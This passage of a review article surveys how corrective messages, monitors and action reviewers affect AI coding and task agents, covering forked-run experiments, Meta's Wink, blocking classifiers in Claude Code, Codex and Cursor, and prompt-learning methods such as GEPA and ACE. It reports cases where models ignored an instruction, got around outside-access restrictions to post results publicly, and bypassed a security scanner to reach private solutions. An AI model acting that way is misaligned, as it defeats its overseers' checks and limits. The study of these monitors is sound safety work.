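| HumanEval (% correct) | 52.0 | 31.7 | 62.8 |
| AIME 2025 (problems solved out of 30) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The instruction to switch raised the final score by 17.44 points on GSM8K and 10.8 on HumanEval. The difference on AIME is too small to be meaningful. When asked only to reconsider, the agent chose each time to keep using supervised fine-tuning, but its HumanEval score still ended 20 points below that of the original run.

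The experiment shows that the agent could carry out a different method once it had to, and that a better result was possible from the same point. It does not show how often such a message would help, because it covers only three runs with one branch per message. The researchers also chose the branching points and the alternative methods after the original runs had ended. Someone supervising a live run would have to notice that the method had stalled and pick a better one without knowing how the run would turn out.

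An agent may not change its method even when feedback names an alternative. In other runs, Lim and colleagues added a second agent that reviewed the trained models and suggested improvements. Across the runs they examined, one per benchmark, the main agent adopted all 22 suggestions for adjusting its current method and none of the 21 for changing it, though many of the 21 repeated one idea. On HumanEval, the reviewer recommended reinforcement learning in 11 of 14 reviews, and the main agent wrote scripts for it but never ran them.

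The reviewer's suggestion was about as specific as the researchers' instruction, but the agent acted only on the instruction. It may have treated the researchers' message as an order and the reviewer's as optional advice. A fairer test of the effect of specific content would send both messages in the same form and from the same source.

### Reminders of an earlier diagnosis

Zhao and colleagues combined guidance for the next attempt with messages sent during the attempt itself. They tested this on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a bank, and must follow company rules. Qwen3.7-max failed 123 of the 261 tasks, 83 of them bank tasks. The agent retried only the failed tasks, up to three times each, so the experiment cannot show whether the messages would have made successful runs fail.

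After each failure, AgentTether looks for the steps that most likely caused it. A second model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, writes a diagnosis, which the harness turns into short instructions at the start of the next attempt. The instructions name the type of action and the rule it broke but leave out exact values, for example that the agent should use an account eligible for savings. A memory records which problems the agent has already fixed, so it does not repeat an old mistake while correcting a new one.

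During the next attempt, the harness checks whether the agent is repeating itself, departing from the instructions or leaving a required correction undone. It can add a reminder to a tool call's result, which the agent reads just before choosing its next action. If the agent is about to end the conversation too early, the harness can instead insert a message that appears to come from the user. Zhao and colleagues reserve these messages for more serious cases. To avoid excessive control, the harness limits how often it intervenes, and after the agent has made the required corrections, the harness intervenes only to break a loop.

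| Failed tasks solved within three retries | All (123) | Bank (83) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retries | 53 | 22 |
| Evaluator's assessment of the failure | 48 | 17 |
| Reflexion | 55 | 22 |
| Diagnosis at the start of each retry | 74 | 39 |
| Diagnosis and messages during the retry | 85 | 49 |

Most of the improvement came from the diagnosis at the start, which added 21 solved tasks over plain retries. The messages during the run added 11 more. With them, the agent solved 16 tasks it had failed with the diagnosis alone, but failed five it had solved. This gain was statistically significant only on the bank's tasks, where the agent gained 13 and lost three. With GPT-5.4 on the same bank's tasks, plain retries solved 15 of 86 failures, the diagnosis raised this to 52, and adding the messages raised it to 56. The diagnosis had already fixed more of the failures, so fewer were left for the messages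 to correct.

The quality of the diagnosis seems to matter more than the reminders. AgentTether's diagnosis relies partly on a model trained on successful runs to find suspicious steps. Without this model, the rest of the system, including its messages during the run, solved 46.3 percent of the failed tasks, hardly more than the 43.1 percent solved by plain retries.

The benchmark's results also determined which tasks got another attempt, and the diagnosis used evidence from the failed evaluation. Like other gains measured with oracle labels, this one may therefore shrink in real use.

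### Does guidance fade during a run?

Zhao and colleagues justify reminders by arguing that guidance given at the start of a run loses its effect as the run gets longer. They followed 173 retries in which the agent received the diagnosis at the start and no reminders, and recorded when it first broke one of the diagnosis's instructions. Almost all agents complied at first, but the share that had not yet broken an instruction fell to 71 percent by step 5 and to half by step 13.

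A run counts as non-compliant from its first violation onwards, so the share of compliant runs can only fall, and the decline doesn't show that the guidance faded. If agents had a constant 5 percent risk of breaking an instruction at every step, 51 percent of runs would have no violations after 13 steps. The published figures give an average risk of about 6 percent per step up to step 5 and about 4 percent after that. The agents therefore did not become more likely to violate the guidance over time. Longer runs still gave them more chances to do so, and reminders can be useful for that reason alone.

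Too many reminders may cause harm. The 13 bank tasks that succeeded only with the messages had an average of 11.3 messages each, while the three that failed only with them had 29.3. Zhao and colleagues suggest that repeated warnings around a necessary action made the agent plan again instead of carrying it out. But the failures could instead have caused the extra messages, since an agent that keeps failing makes more attempts and triggers more warnings.

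### When to send a message

The critic's earliest interventions did the most harm because they reached the agent before it had made any mistake. Simply blocking interventions before step 5 brought Qwen's HotPotQA score to 53 percent, close to the 54 percent it reached with the critic's best threshold. Both were below the 57 percent Qwen scored without any intervention.

Guidance also helps less when it comes too late. In *RIPPLE*, sending the same full critique five turns later lowered recovery by 16.9 points, which removed most of the critique's benefit. The agent may have built on its mistake in the meantime. But the measure would also put late messages at a disadvantage if the eight turns allowed for recovery started at the fork, because the agent would have had only three left after reading the delayed critique.

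The version of LivePlan that asked for advice every five steps could get advice that was wrong or late. In one run, DeepSeek-V3 found the faulty code at step 10, but the adviser wrongly concluded that it had not and told it to keep looking. Five steps later, the adviser suggested a repair, but the agent had already decided to stop. On SWE-bench Pro, this version rescued slightly more tasks than LivePlan but spoiled 44, compared with 11 for LivePlan. This is a good reason to wait for a visible problem before giving advice, and it also applies to systems such as Wink, which reviews coding agents at regular intervals.

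In all 244 tasks that LivePlan rescued, the first message came in the first third of the run. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that early intervention leaves enough time to recover, but they do not report the same figure for the tasks that stayed unsolved. LivePlan sent messages in 83 to 94 percent of the runs on SWE-bench Pro, so an early first message may have been just as common in runs that failed.

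### How much of the effect could be chance

Liu and colleagues reran the no-advice agents on SWE-bench Pro. Even at temperature zero, 12 to 20 percent of the tasks had a different outcome. Some of the 244 rescues and 37 losses would therefore have happened without advice.

The repeated runs also suggest that DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini scored low by chance in their first runs. Each task whose outcome changed was presumably solved in one of the two runs. If we count these tasks as half solved, DeepSeek-V3 averages about 25 percent without advice, instead of the 21.8 percent in the main comparison, and Gemini about 17 percent instead of 13.2. LivePlan's gain then shrinks from 12.3 to about 9 points for DeepSeek-V3 and from 15.2 to about 11 for Gemini. The gain for MiniMax stays at about 5 points.

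To account for this variation, Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the tasks that had the same outcome both times. LivePlan still gained 7.2 points with DeepSeek-V3, 9.9 with Gemini and 3.4 with MiniMax. The fixed messages gained 0.5, 3.8 and 0 points with the same models, which strengthens the case for specific advice.

This check removes less of the chance variation than it appears to. An agent that solves a task one time in five has a 64 percent chance of failing it twice in a row. The task then counts as a consistent failure, but the agent may still solve it by luck in a third run. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini failed at least 80 percent of the remaining tasks, so lucky successes would probably outnumber unlucky failures even without advice. A third run without advice would have measured the difference.

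Chance matters even more with only three forked runs. When Lim and colleagues ran Claude Code with Opus 4.6 three times without guidance, the standard deviation of the final score was 9.6 points on GSM8K and 10.4 on HumanEval. The instruction's 10.8-point gain on HumanEval is about one standard deviation. The original run and the branch asked to reconsider differed by 20 points on the same benchmark, although both used supervised fine-tuning. Either the request lowered the score, or two continuations from the same point can differ by more than the instruction seemed to gain. The GSM8K result is more convincing because both branches with the old method ended near 48 percent.

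Liu and colleagues recommend repeating paired runs to estimate how a message changes the probability of success, but a precise estimate takes many runs. At a fork where the agent has a 50 percent chance of success, ten continuations with the message and ten without it leave a standard error of 22 percentage points in the difference. For measuring the average effect of a type of message, forking many different runs and continuing each branch a few times is more efficient than repeating one fork.

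## Corrective messages in deployed coding agents

A company that runs a coding agent for thousands of developers has enough runs to detect small effects that a few forked runs would miss. But real tasks rarely come with a test of whether the agent succeeded, so companies mostly use other measures, such as whether the agent stopped misbehaving or how often a person had to step in. Most published figures also come from the company that makes the product.

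### Wink

Developers at Meta use a coding agent inside the editor VS Code. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Wink*, describe a system that monitors this agent and sends it guidance when it goes wrong. They first read hundreds of runs that developers had marked with "Dislike" and sorted the misbehaviour into three classes. A language model then looked for the same problems in about 43,000 ordinary runs from five weeks:

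| Class | Typical behaviour | Share of runs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specification drift | Doesn't follow the user's instructions | 16.0 |
| Specification drift | Makes changes nobody asked for | 6.6 |
| Reasoning problems | Repeats the same actions in a loop | 5.2 |
| Tool call failures | Keeps calling tools incorrectly | 14.0 |
| Any of these | | 29.2 |

These shares are estimates. Nanda and colleagues required the classifier to be right in at least 80 percent of the cases it flagged, so up to a fifth may be false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5, the stronger model, failed to follow instructions in 13.2 percent of runs, compared with 18.7 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got into loops more often (3.6 versus 2.2 percent) and had about as many tool call failures.

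At fixed intervals, the harness sends the trajectory so far to a language model, which decides whether and how the agent is misbehaving. If it is, the system writes guidance as dos and don'ts, and the harness adds this to the agent's context inside tags that mark it as a system reminder. The developer doesn't see the guidance. The agent keeps working during the check, which avoids delays, but the guidance sometimes arrives after the agent has recovered.

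In one run, the developer had asked for a thorough review with a particular tool, but the agent started reading the code by hand. It then received guidance to call the tool, along with the right settings, and did so. In another run, the agent's tests could not run until it ran a setup script, and the guidance included the command. Both messages were specific, like the advice that worked in the controlled trials.

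### What Wink's recovery rate measures

The paper's most prominent result is that the agent recovered in 90.9 percent of the 5,194 runs in which it received one message. It recovered in 79.1 percent of the 5,360 runs in which it received several. A language model judged recovery from the 15 steps after a message, counting a run as recovered if the detected misbehaviour had stopped and the agent was clearly making progress.

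This figure is not the recovery rate in the break-even condition, because an agent can stop looping and still fail the task, and it might have stopped without the message. False alarms also inflate the figure, because an agent that wasn't misbehaving will usually look fine afterwards.

The 90.9 percent figure is also subject to selection, because if the misbehaviour continues after the first message, the system is likely to send a second one, which moves the run to the other group. The combined rate of about 85 percent is therefore more representative. When the researchers checked tens of the judge's decisions by hand, its "recovered" verdicts were right 86 percent of the time.

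A separate test included a control group of runs, in which the system detected misbehaviour but sent no guidance. The detector flagged 18.6 percent of its checks in that group and 15.1 percent in the group that received guidance, a reduction of about a fifth. This understates the effect of a message once it arrives, since no message can prevent the misbehaviour that triggers it, but the result is still much more modest than a 90 percent recovery rate.

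Nanda and colleagues report that this difference is highly statistically significant, but their calculation treats all the checks as independent. There were more than five checks per run, and one long loop can trigger several flags. If all the checks in a run always agreed, the difference would no longer be significant. The true level of significance is probably between these two extremes.

### The live comparison

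The best evidence that Wink's messages help comes from a 15-day test on live traffic, with the system switched on for half of it:

| | Change with Wink |
|---|---|
| Failed tool calls | −4.2% (from 5.29 to 5.07 percent of calls) |
| Tokens per session | −5.3% |
| Interventions by engineers per session | −4.2% |
| Running time per session | −4.3% (not statistically significant) |

These averages include sessions without messages, so the effect in sessions with messages must be larger. If 29 percent of sessions received messages and were otherwise typical, a 4.2 percent reduction overall would mean a reduction of about 14 percent in those sessions. But those sessions probably had more problems than average to begin with, which would make the relative reduction smaller.

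The drop in interventions by engineers is the most useful result because it reflects how much correction people thought the agent needed. The test didn't measure whether the agent completed more tasks or wrote better code. No group received a generic message, so we can't tell how much the specific guidance contributed.

Four members of the team read a sample of the runs that did not recover. In 37 percent of them the agent ignored the guidance, in 22 percent it ended the task too early, and in 19 percent a tool or the editor broke. If the sample is representative, the agent ignored the guidance in only about 6 percent of all runs with messages.

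How the harness delivers a message may affect whether the agent follows it. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, an agent whose harness sends short reminders, such as to run the tests after an edit, just before the agent tends to go wrong. In early experiments, the agent complied more often when the reminder appeared as a user message than as a system message, but the paper gives no figures for this. OpenDev also limits how often it repeats some reminders and then accepts the agent's decision, which avoids a loop of warnings.

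### From a blocked action to a new attempt

Wink leaves the agent free to ignore its guidance. Other products review an action before it runs and can block it, and the agent then reads a message about the refusal. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how this works in Claude Code, the company's coding agent:

1. Claude proposes an action. Reading files and editing files in the project usually need no review, and the user's settings may allow other actions. Most other actions go to a classifier, which is a second model.
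2. The classifier reads the user's messages and Claude's tool calls. It doesn't read Claude's explanations, so Claude can't talk it into approving a dangerous action.
3. If the classifier objects, the action does not run. The harness returns the refusal as the result of the tool call, with an instruction to find a safer path and not to work around the block.
4. Claude reads the refusal and proposes a different action or asks the user.
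5. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness stops relying on the classifier and asks the user to decide.

In the original design, the harness ended a run at the limit if no user was present to ask. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the refused action still does not execute, but Claude keeps working.

In most sessions, the reason given for a refusal is now just the name of the rule that the classifier applied, such as "Data Exfiltration", rather than a written explanation. From this, the agent can identify the kind of harm the classifier flagged, but not which part of the command triggered the refusal. The user can clear many refusals by saying in the next message that they intended the action.

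Some refusals are mistakes. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 harmless real tool calls and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. At these rates, if fewer than about one in 200 proposed actions is dangerous, most blocks will stop harmless ones. Many agents that read a refusal may therefore have done nothing wrong, and the best outcome for them is to reach the same goal another way with little extra work.

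Codex has a similar feature, in which a second agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox, the restricted environment where Codex normally works. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that after a refusal, Codex receives the reviewer's reasons and an instruction to continue only with a "materially safer" alternative or else stop and ask. The harness interrupts Codex after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. If the review times out, Codex instead receives a message that a timeout alone doesn't mean the action is unsafe.

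### What the developers report

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) states that after a block, Claude "usually" finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. The post gives no figure and doesn't separate the two outcomes. An agent that asks for permission has respected the block but hasn't necessarily found a better action.

Anthropic also describes three incidents from its own offices. In the first, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked this, and the user was asked what to do next. In the second, the classifier blocked commands that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In the third, it blocked a request for full administrative access when the task needed only permission to read billing data. Each time, Claude then found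 a safer way or checked with the user.

Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that the software company Gusto found a refusal in about 10 percent of its session transcripts. One engineer there recalled that when auto mode stopped him, it "made sense and explained why". This customer testimony, published on Anthropic's website, is evidence that a person found the explanation reasonable, but not that the agent made good use of it.

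*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in internal use at OpenAI, Codex continues after a refusal and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. In the paper's illustration, 720 of 10,000 actions needed a review and seven were refused. Codex continued in a safer way after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after three.

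Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, also returns an explanation when its reviewer blocks an action. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it checks, and that about 7 percent of chats using Auto-review interrupt the user at least once. They conclude that the agent can use the explanation to continue after most blocks.

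The two percentages can't establish this, because one is a share of actions and the other is a share of chats. Suppose each reviewed action has an independent 4 percent chance of being blocked. With ten reviewed actions per chat, about a third of chats would contain a block, so most blocks would have been resolved without the user. With two reviewed actions per chat, only 8 percent of chats would contain a block, and nearly all of those would have led to an interruption.

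Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor describe what agents did after a refusal with a reason, but not what the same agents would have done after a refusal without one, so these figures don't show the effect of the reason itself.

### The block and the message

These products block an action and also send the agent a message. The block prevents the action whatever the agent reads or intends, while the message can only affect what the agent does next. A drop in harmful actions may therefore come entirely from the block.

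Anthropic's largest experiment measured how often dangerous commands were blocked. The company had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. No dangerous command ran, and no agent had to respond to a refusal.

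Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Here agents did read the refusals, but the comparison can't separate the effect of reading them from the effect of the blocks themselves, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

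*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), an academic comparison, has the same limit. It presents a reviewer called Caper, which runs each command in a copy of the workspace and checks the effects before deciding whether to block it. On 682 tasks with a risk of harm, 6.7 percent ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent with six existing systems. In the researchers' own harness, all the systems undid a blocked command and returned a reason in the same way. The comparison is therefore a fair test of the decision to block, but it does not show whether the reason helped.

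A developer could test the effect of the message by keeping the rules for blocking actions the same and varying only the text. After each blocked action, the agent would randomly get a bare refusal, the name of a rule or a full explanation. The developer would count how often the agent found an acceptable alternative, tried the same thing in another form, asked the user or gave up, and how often it completed the task.

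A bare refusal might do fairly well in such a test, because it forces the agent to do something different. But the new action may be no better. When Gumaan blocked repeated moves in games, the small models mostly made other illegal moves. An explanation would be worth adding if it led to fewer bad substitutes than a block alone.

### Mistakes and disregarded instructions

Whether a message can correct an agent also depends on why the agent chose the action, whereas a block works the same way whatever the reason. Anthropic lists four reasons for a dangerous action: the agent may misjudge its effects, go beyond what the user authorised, follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page, or pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see the last of these in practice.

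Suppose an agent is about to delete a shared database that it mistakes for a test copy. Once the agent learns from a message that other people use the database, it no longer has a reason to delete it. The correction serves the goal the agent already has.

The case is different when an agent uses a password it happened to find because its own access has failed. The agent may already know that nobody gave it permission. If it does, the refusal adds no new information about the task, only a limit that makes it harder to complete. Trębacz and colleagues note that an agent built to complete tasks is under pressure to treat such a limit as one more obstacle. This is presumably why both Claude Code and Codex add an instruction not to seek the same result another way.

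Wink's results mostly concern the first kind of problem. An agent benefits from correcting the wrong arguments in a tool call or getting out of a loop. Specification drift could include both kinds, since an agent may overlook an instruction or disregard it, and the classifier doesn't distinguish between the two.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that disobeyed an instruction about where to post its results. OpenAI was testing the model, which was built to work alone for long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's rules asked for results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model followed the contest's rules, got around the restrictions on outside access and posted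 its results publicly.

The standing instruction that failed was in place before the model did anything wrong, and OpenAI describes no corrective message during the run. The case therefore doesn't show whether such a message would have stopped the model.

Whether a reminder would have helped probably depends on why the model didn't follow the Slack instruction. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well on long runs and that training them to remember better helped. If the model had forgotten the instruction, a reminder just before it posted might have been enough. If it had weighed the two instructions and chosen the contest's, a reminder would only have repeated the one it had rejected. OpenAI's account doesn't establish which happened.

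Standing instructions also fail in ordinary coding work. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) compared the instructions that projects keep in files for coding agents with the code the agents then wrote. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but essentially never followed some of them.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with an enforced block. Three coding agents worked on tasks that might lead them to do something forbidden, such as use an access route marked as off limits. In the 90 runs with a filter that blocked forbidden requests, agents attempted a forbidden request in three runs without the rules file and in two runs with it. The filter stopped every forbidden request. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference, and a setup mistake prevented Dhuri from testing most of the rules without the filter.

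The file had a clearer effect on ordinary tasks, where it lowered one agent's score. It contained instructions to add a safeguard against duplicate requests and to do exactly what the task specified, but the tasks did not specify the safeguard. Codex prioritised the safeguard, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Codex failed the tests because it followed an instruction, so disobedience is not the only risk. Dhuri wrote both the file and the tests, and the tests rewarded following the task wherever it conflicted with the file.

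An instruction can also be lost during a run. If a user tells Claude Code "don't push", the classifier blocks matching actions only while that message remains in the transcript, and compaction may remove it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule in the settings for anything that must never happen.

A second case in OpenAI's account comes closer to testing the effect of a refusal. The model was trying to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it. It pursued the same goal by another route and wrote in its reasoning that it was doing so to get past the scanner. OpenAI doesn't report whether the scanner gave a reason. But the model evidently understood that the scanner was blocking it, so a clearer explanation might not have changed its behavior much.

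OpenAI responded by pausing access to the model, training it further and adding a monitor that checks the whole trajectory instead of single actions. If the model appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the missed ones to be minor.

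## Lessons written for later tasks

People usually write the rule files that coding agents read before starting work. An agent system can also write such rules, based on what happened on earlier tasks. Reflexion doesn't do this because it uses its memory only for further attempts at the same task.

To turn one task into guidance for others, the harness saves the trajectory and its outcome. A model uses these to identify which decision mattered and write a rule. The system may test the rule before storing it. When a new task begins, the harness adds the stored rules to the agent's context, either all of them or only those from similar tasks.

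*ExpeL* (2023) is an early example. Its agent works through training tasks, and a model extracts insights that the agent reads before new tasks. The insights were short enough to fit into the context together, and they helped the agent outperform plain ReAct. Results with newer models are mixed. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, ran ExpeL with three recent models on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science. It beat ReAct in six of the nine pairings of model and benchmark and did worse in three. On ALFWorld, using ExpeL instead of ReAct raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 72.7 to 96.7 percent, while Llama 4 Scout's fell from 29.3 to 7.2 percent.

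The agent reads a stored lesson before anyone knows whether the run will fail, so p in the break-even condition is the agent's ordinary failure rate. An experiment that compares agents with and without lessons, giving each one attempt per new task, needs no retry control.

### Searching for a better prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, present a method that writes lessons into a system's prompt and tests each new version before keeping it. It works as follows:

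1. GEPA sets aside some training tasks for selection and scores the original prompt on each of them. This prompt is the first in a pool.
2. It picks a prompt from the pool to improve. Only prompts with the best score so far on at least one selection task qualify, unless another prompt is at least as good everywhere and better somewhere. Prompts that lead on more tasks have a higher chance.
3. The system runs on a small batch of other training tasks. GEPA collects its reasoning, its tool calls, the scores and any text from the evaluation, such as compiler errors.
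4. A language model reads the prompt and this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
5. The system repeats the batch with the new prompt. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on all the selection tasks.
6. This continues until the budget of runs is used up. GEPA then returns the prompt with the highest average on the selection tasks.

The second step preserves unusual lessons. Suppose one prompt solves eight of ten selection tasks and another solves only three, but one of those three is a task that no other prompt solves. The weaker prompt stays in the pool because it may contain a lesson that the stronger one lacks. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, this approach gained 12.4 points over the original prompt, compared with 6.1 points when GEPA always worked on the best prompt.

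Agrawal and colleagues tested GEPA on six benchmarks, including HotPotQA, competition maths and instruction following. They compared it with MIPROv2, which optimises instructions and worked examples together, and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method.

| Average score on six benchmarks | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 45.2 | 53.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 47.8 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 48.9 | – |
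| GEPA | 54.9 | 65.2 |

GRPO used 24,000 runs per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. GRPO did better only on AIME 2025, where it scored 38 percent and GEPA scored 32. Prompts that GEPA had developed with Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 mini's average by 9 points, so the lessons helped more than one model.

The largest gains were on HotPotQA, where GPT-4.1 mini went from 38 to 69 percent. The original prompt for the second search was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA replaced it with instructions to find documents the first search had missed, along with examples. For instance, if a question asks for the population of a whole region and the first search found only a parish, the next query should name the region. A person might have put much of this in the original prompt. Huang and colleagues raised the same objection to Self-Refine, and a comparison with a carefully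 written prompt would show how much GEPA adds.

### Following a rule and learning one

Ray and Goyal (2026), in *From Agent Failures to Text Policies*, ask where learning from failure breaks down. They divide it into four parts:

- execution: whether the agent can follow a useful rule;
- evidence: whether the trajectory shows which decision mattered;
- update: whether a model can turn that evidence into a rule for other tasks;
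- selection: whether a test can keep the helpful rules and reject the harmful ones.

If any one of these fails, so does the whole process. Ray and Goyal tested them with Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, mainly on TextWorldExpress, a collection of short text games. The eight types of game include finding a coin in a house, reading a map, sorting objects and playing Simon Says.

To test execution, they gave the agents eight human-written rules, one for each type of game. They then had the models write rules from their own training runs in three ways. In the first, the model read three runs of a game, either as short summaries or as traces of every step. In the second, the harness went back to a state in a failed run and tried two actions from there, so the model could compare the outcomes. In the third, GEPA searched for a better prompt. All comparisons used new games.

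| Source of the rules | Games per condition | Change in success over the fixed prompt (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 160 | +5.0 | 1.9 to 9.4 |
| Model, from summaries | 160 | −5.6 | not reported |
| Model, from step traces | 160 | −1.9 | −5.6 to 1.9 |
| Model, from branches at the same state | 320 | −1.25 | −3.75 to 0 |
| GEPA | 160 | +1.25 | −3.1 to 5.6 |

The rules written by people raised success from 15.6 to 20.6 percent, or from 25 games to 33. Five of the eight extra wins came from the coin and sorting games, and success did not change in three types of game. The gain is small, but it shows that these models could act on a good rule.

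None of the learned rules reliably beat the fixed prompt. The agents won 27 games with the fixed prompt, 24 with rules from step traces and 18 with rules from summaries. Rules from traces did 3.75 points better than rules from summaries, but only because the summary rules were so harmful.

The length limit doesn't explain the difference, because the models could use up to 80 words and the rules written by people had 15 to 38. But the people already knew how each type of game works, while the models had to infer this from a few runs.

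Ray and Goyal also read the 32 rules that the models had written from summaries and traces. Seven were grounded strategies that an agent could carry out. Nine were sensible but too general to affect the next action, nine were based on a misunderstanding of the game, five relied on details such as a particular room, and two were unusable as instructions. Traces helped only slightly. Four of the 16 rules written from traces were grounded, compared with three of the 16 written from summaries. One person sorted the rules and knew where each came from, so the exact counts are uncertain.

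### From a correct comparison to a bad rule

Branching from the same state gives clear evidence about which action is better, but only in that state. Suppose an agent is looking for a coin and stands in a corridor with an open door to the south. Going south leads to the coin and opening a cupboard achieves nothing, so going south is the better choice there. But a rule to go south whenever a door is open will fail in a house where the coin is to the north.

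A usable rule needs a trigger, an action, a scope and any exceptions. The comparison supplies only the action, and the model has to guess the rest from one or a few cases. One of Mistral's rules, based on step traces, had a similar fault. Its trigger was an open door to the south, and its action was to take a coin even if none was in sight.

Selection should catch such mistakes, but it tests each rule on only eight games. The branches produced seven valid rules, and three passed. One of them, a rule for the coin game, cut Mistral's wins on new games from five out of 20 to one. The other two didn't change the number of wins, so this rule accounts for the whole loss of 1.25 points in the table. The test also rejected an arithmetic rule that raised wins from one to two out of 20, though a difference of one game could be luck.

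Eight games are too few to tell useful rules from useless ones. If an agent has a 25 percent chance of winning each game, it has a 39 percent chance of winning more of eight games with a rule that has no effect than with the fixed prompt. A stricter test doesn't simply solve this, because it also rejects useful rules. With scripted agents in another game environment, raising the required improvement lowered success from 56.7 to 46.2 percent.

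GEPA tests its prompts on more tasks but can make the same mistake. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, a version of GEPA that also merges prompts lowered Qwen3 8B's score on the instruction-following benchmark from 36.9 to 28.2 percent, although the prompt had done well on the tasks used to select it.

Ray and Goyal's negative results come from two 7-billion-parameter models from 2024, playing text games. The intervals are wide, and GEPA's includes both a moderate gain and a loss. GEPA also had only about 320 runs per model, a small fraction of its usual number, and the same weak model played the games and wrote the prompts. Agrawal and colleagues got much larger gains with a model of similar size, but mostly on tasks with a few fixed steps, where mistakes are easier to identify than in a long series of actions. A stronger model might also write better rules.

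### Systems that keep many lessons

Larger models have gained more from systems that store many lessons instead of a single rule. ACE, described in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), builds up a playbook of lessons over many tasks. A generator attempts the task and marks which playbook entries helped or misled it. A reflector extracts lessons from the attempt, and a curator turns them into short new entries. Ordinary code then adds these to the playbook and removes duplicates, so no model rewrites the whole text.

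ACE was tested on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps such as email. The same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, filled all three roles, so the gain can't have come from a stronger model's advice.

| AppWorld, average score | |
|---|---|
| ReAct | 42.4 |
| Examples from the training tasks | 46.0 |
| GEPA | 46.4 |
| ACE, no correct answers | 57.2 |
| ACE, with correct answers for training tasks | 59.4 |

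A gain of 15 points without access to correct answers is strong evidence that stored lessons can help an agent. AppWorld suits the method because failed code produces error messages the reflector can use, and because the apps work the same way from one task to the next. A simpler version, with no separate reflector and one pass through the training tasks, still scored 55.1, so most of the benefit came from building up the playbook.

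Results were less consistent on two financial benchmarks that lacked such signals. When ACE updated its playbook during the test without access to the correct answers, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 78.5 percent on one benchmark but fell from 70.7 to 67.3 percent on the other. Dynamic Cheatsheet, which rewrites its notes, lost accuracy on both.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores lessons from an agent's successes and failures without access to correct answers. After each task, a language model judges whether the agent succeeded. The system then writes several short items, each with a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For a new task, the harness retrieves the items from the most similar earlier tasks and adds them to the agent's instructions.

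| Percent of WebArena tasks solved | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Stored trajectories (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Stored procedures (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| ReasoningBank | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, the gains over no memory ranged from 4.6 to 8.3 points. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 4.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 3.4. Bjarnason and colleagues found differences at least as large between identical runs on software repair, so the WebArena results are more convincing.

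Lessons from failures helped modestly. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 46.5 percent with lessons from successes only and 49.7 percent when lessons from failures were added, a difference of about six tasks. The model that judged whether attempts succeeded was right only 72.7 percent of the time, but in simulations, accuracies between 70 and 90 percent gave similar results. This may be because the agent reads the lessons as advice and can ignore those that don't fit.

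These gains show that the failure to learn useful rules isn't general, but they don't contradict Ray and Goyal's results, because the models, the tasks, the number of lessons and almost everything else differ. Nobody seems to have tested human-written rules in the same way on AppWorld or WebArena, so we don't know how much better the learned lessons could be.

### Lessons compared with the original record

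A lesson is a shortened account of what happened, so it should be worth more to the agent than the trajectory it came from. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this by giving agents either stored trajectories or lessons based on them:

| Percent of tasks solved | No memory | All stored trajectories | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
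|---|---|---|---|---|---|
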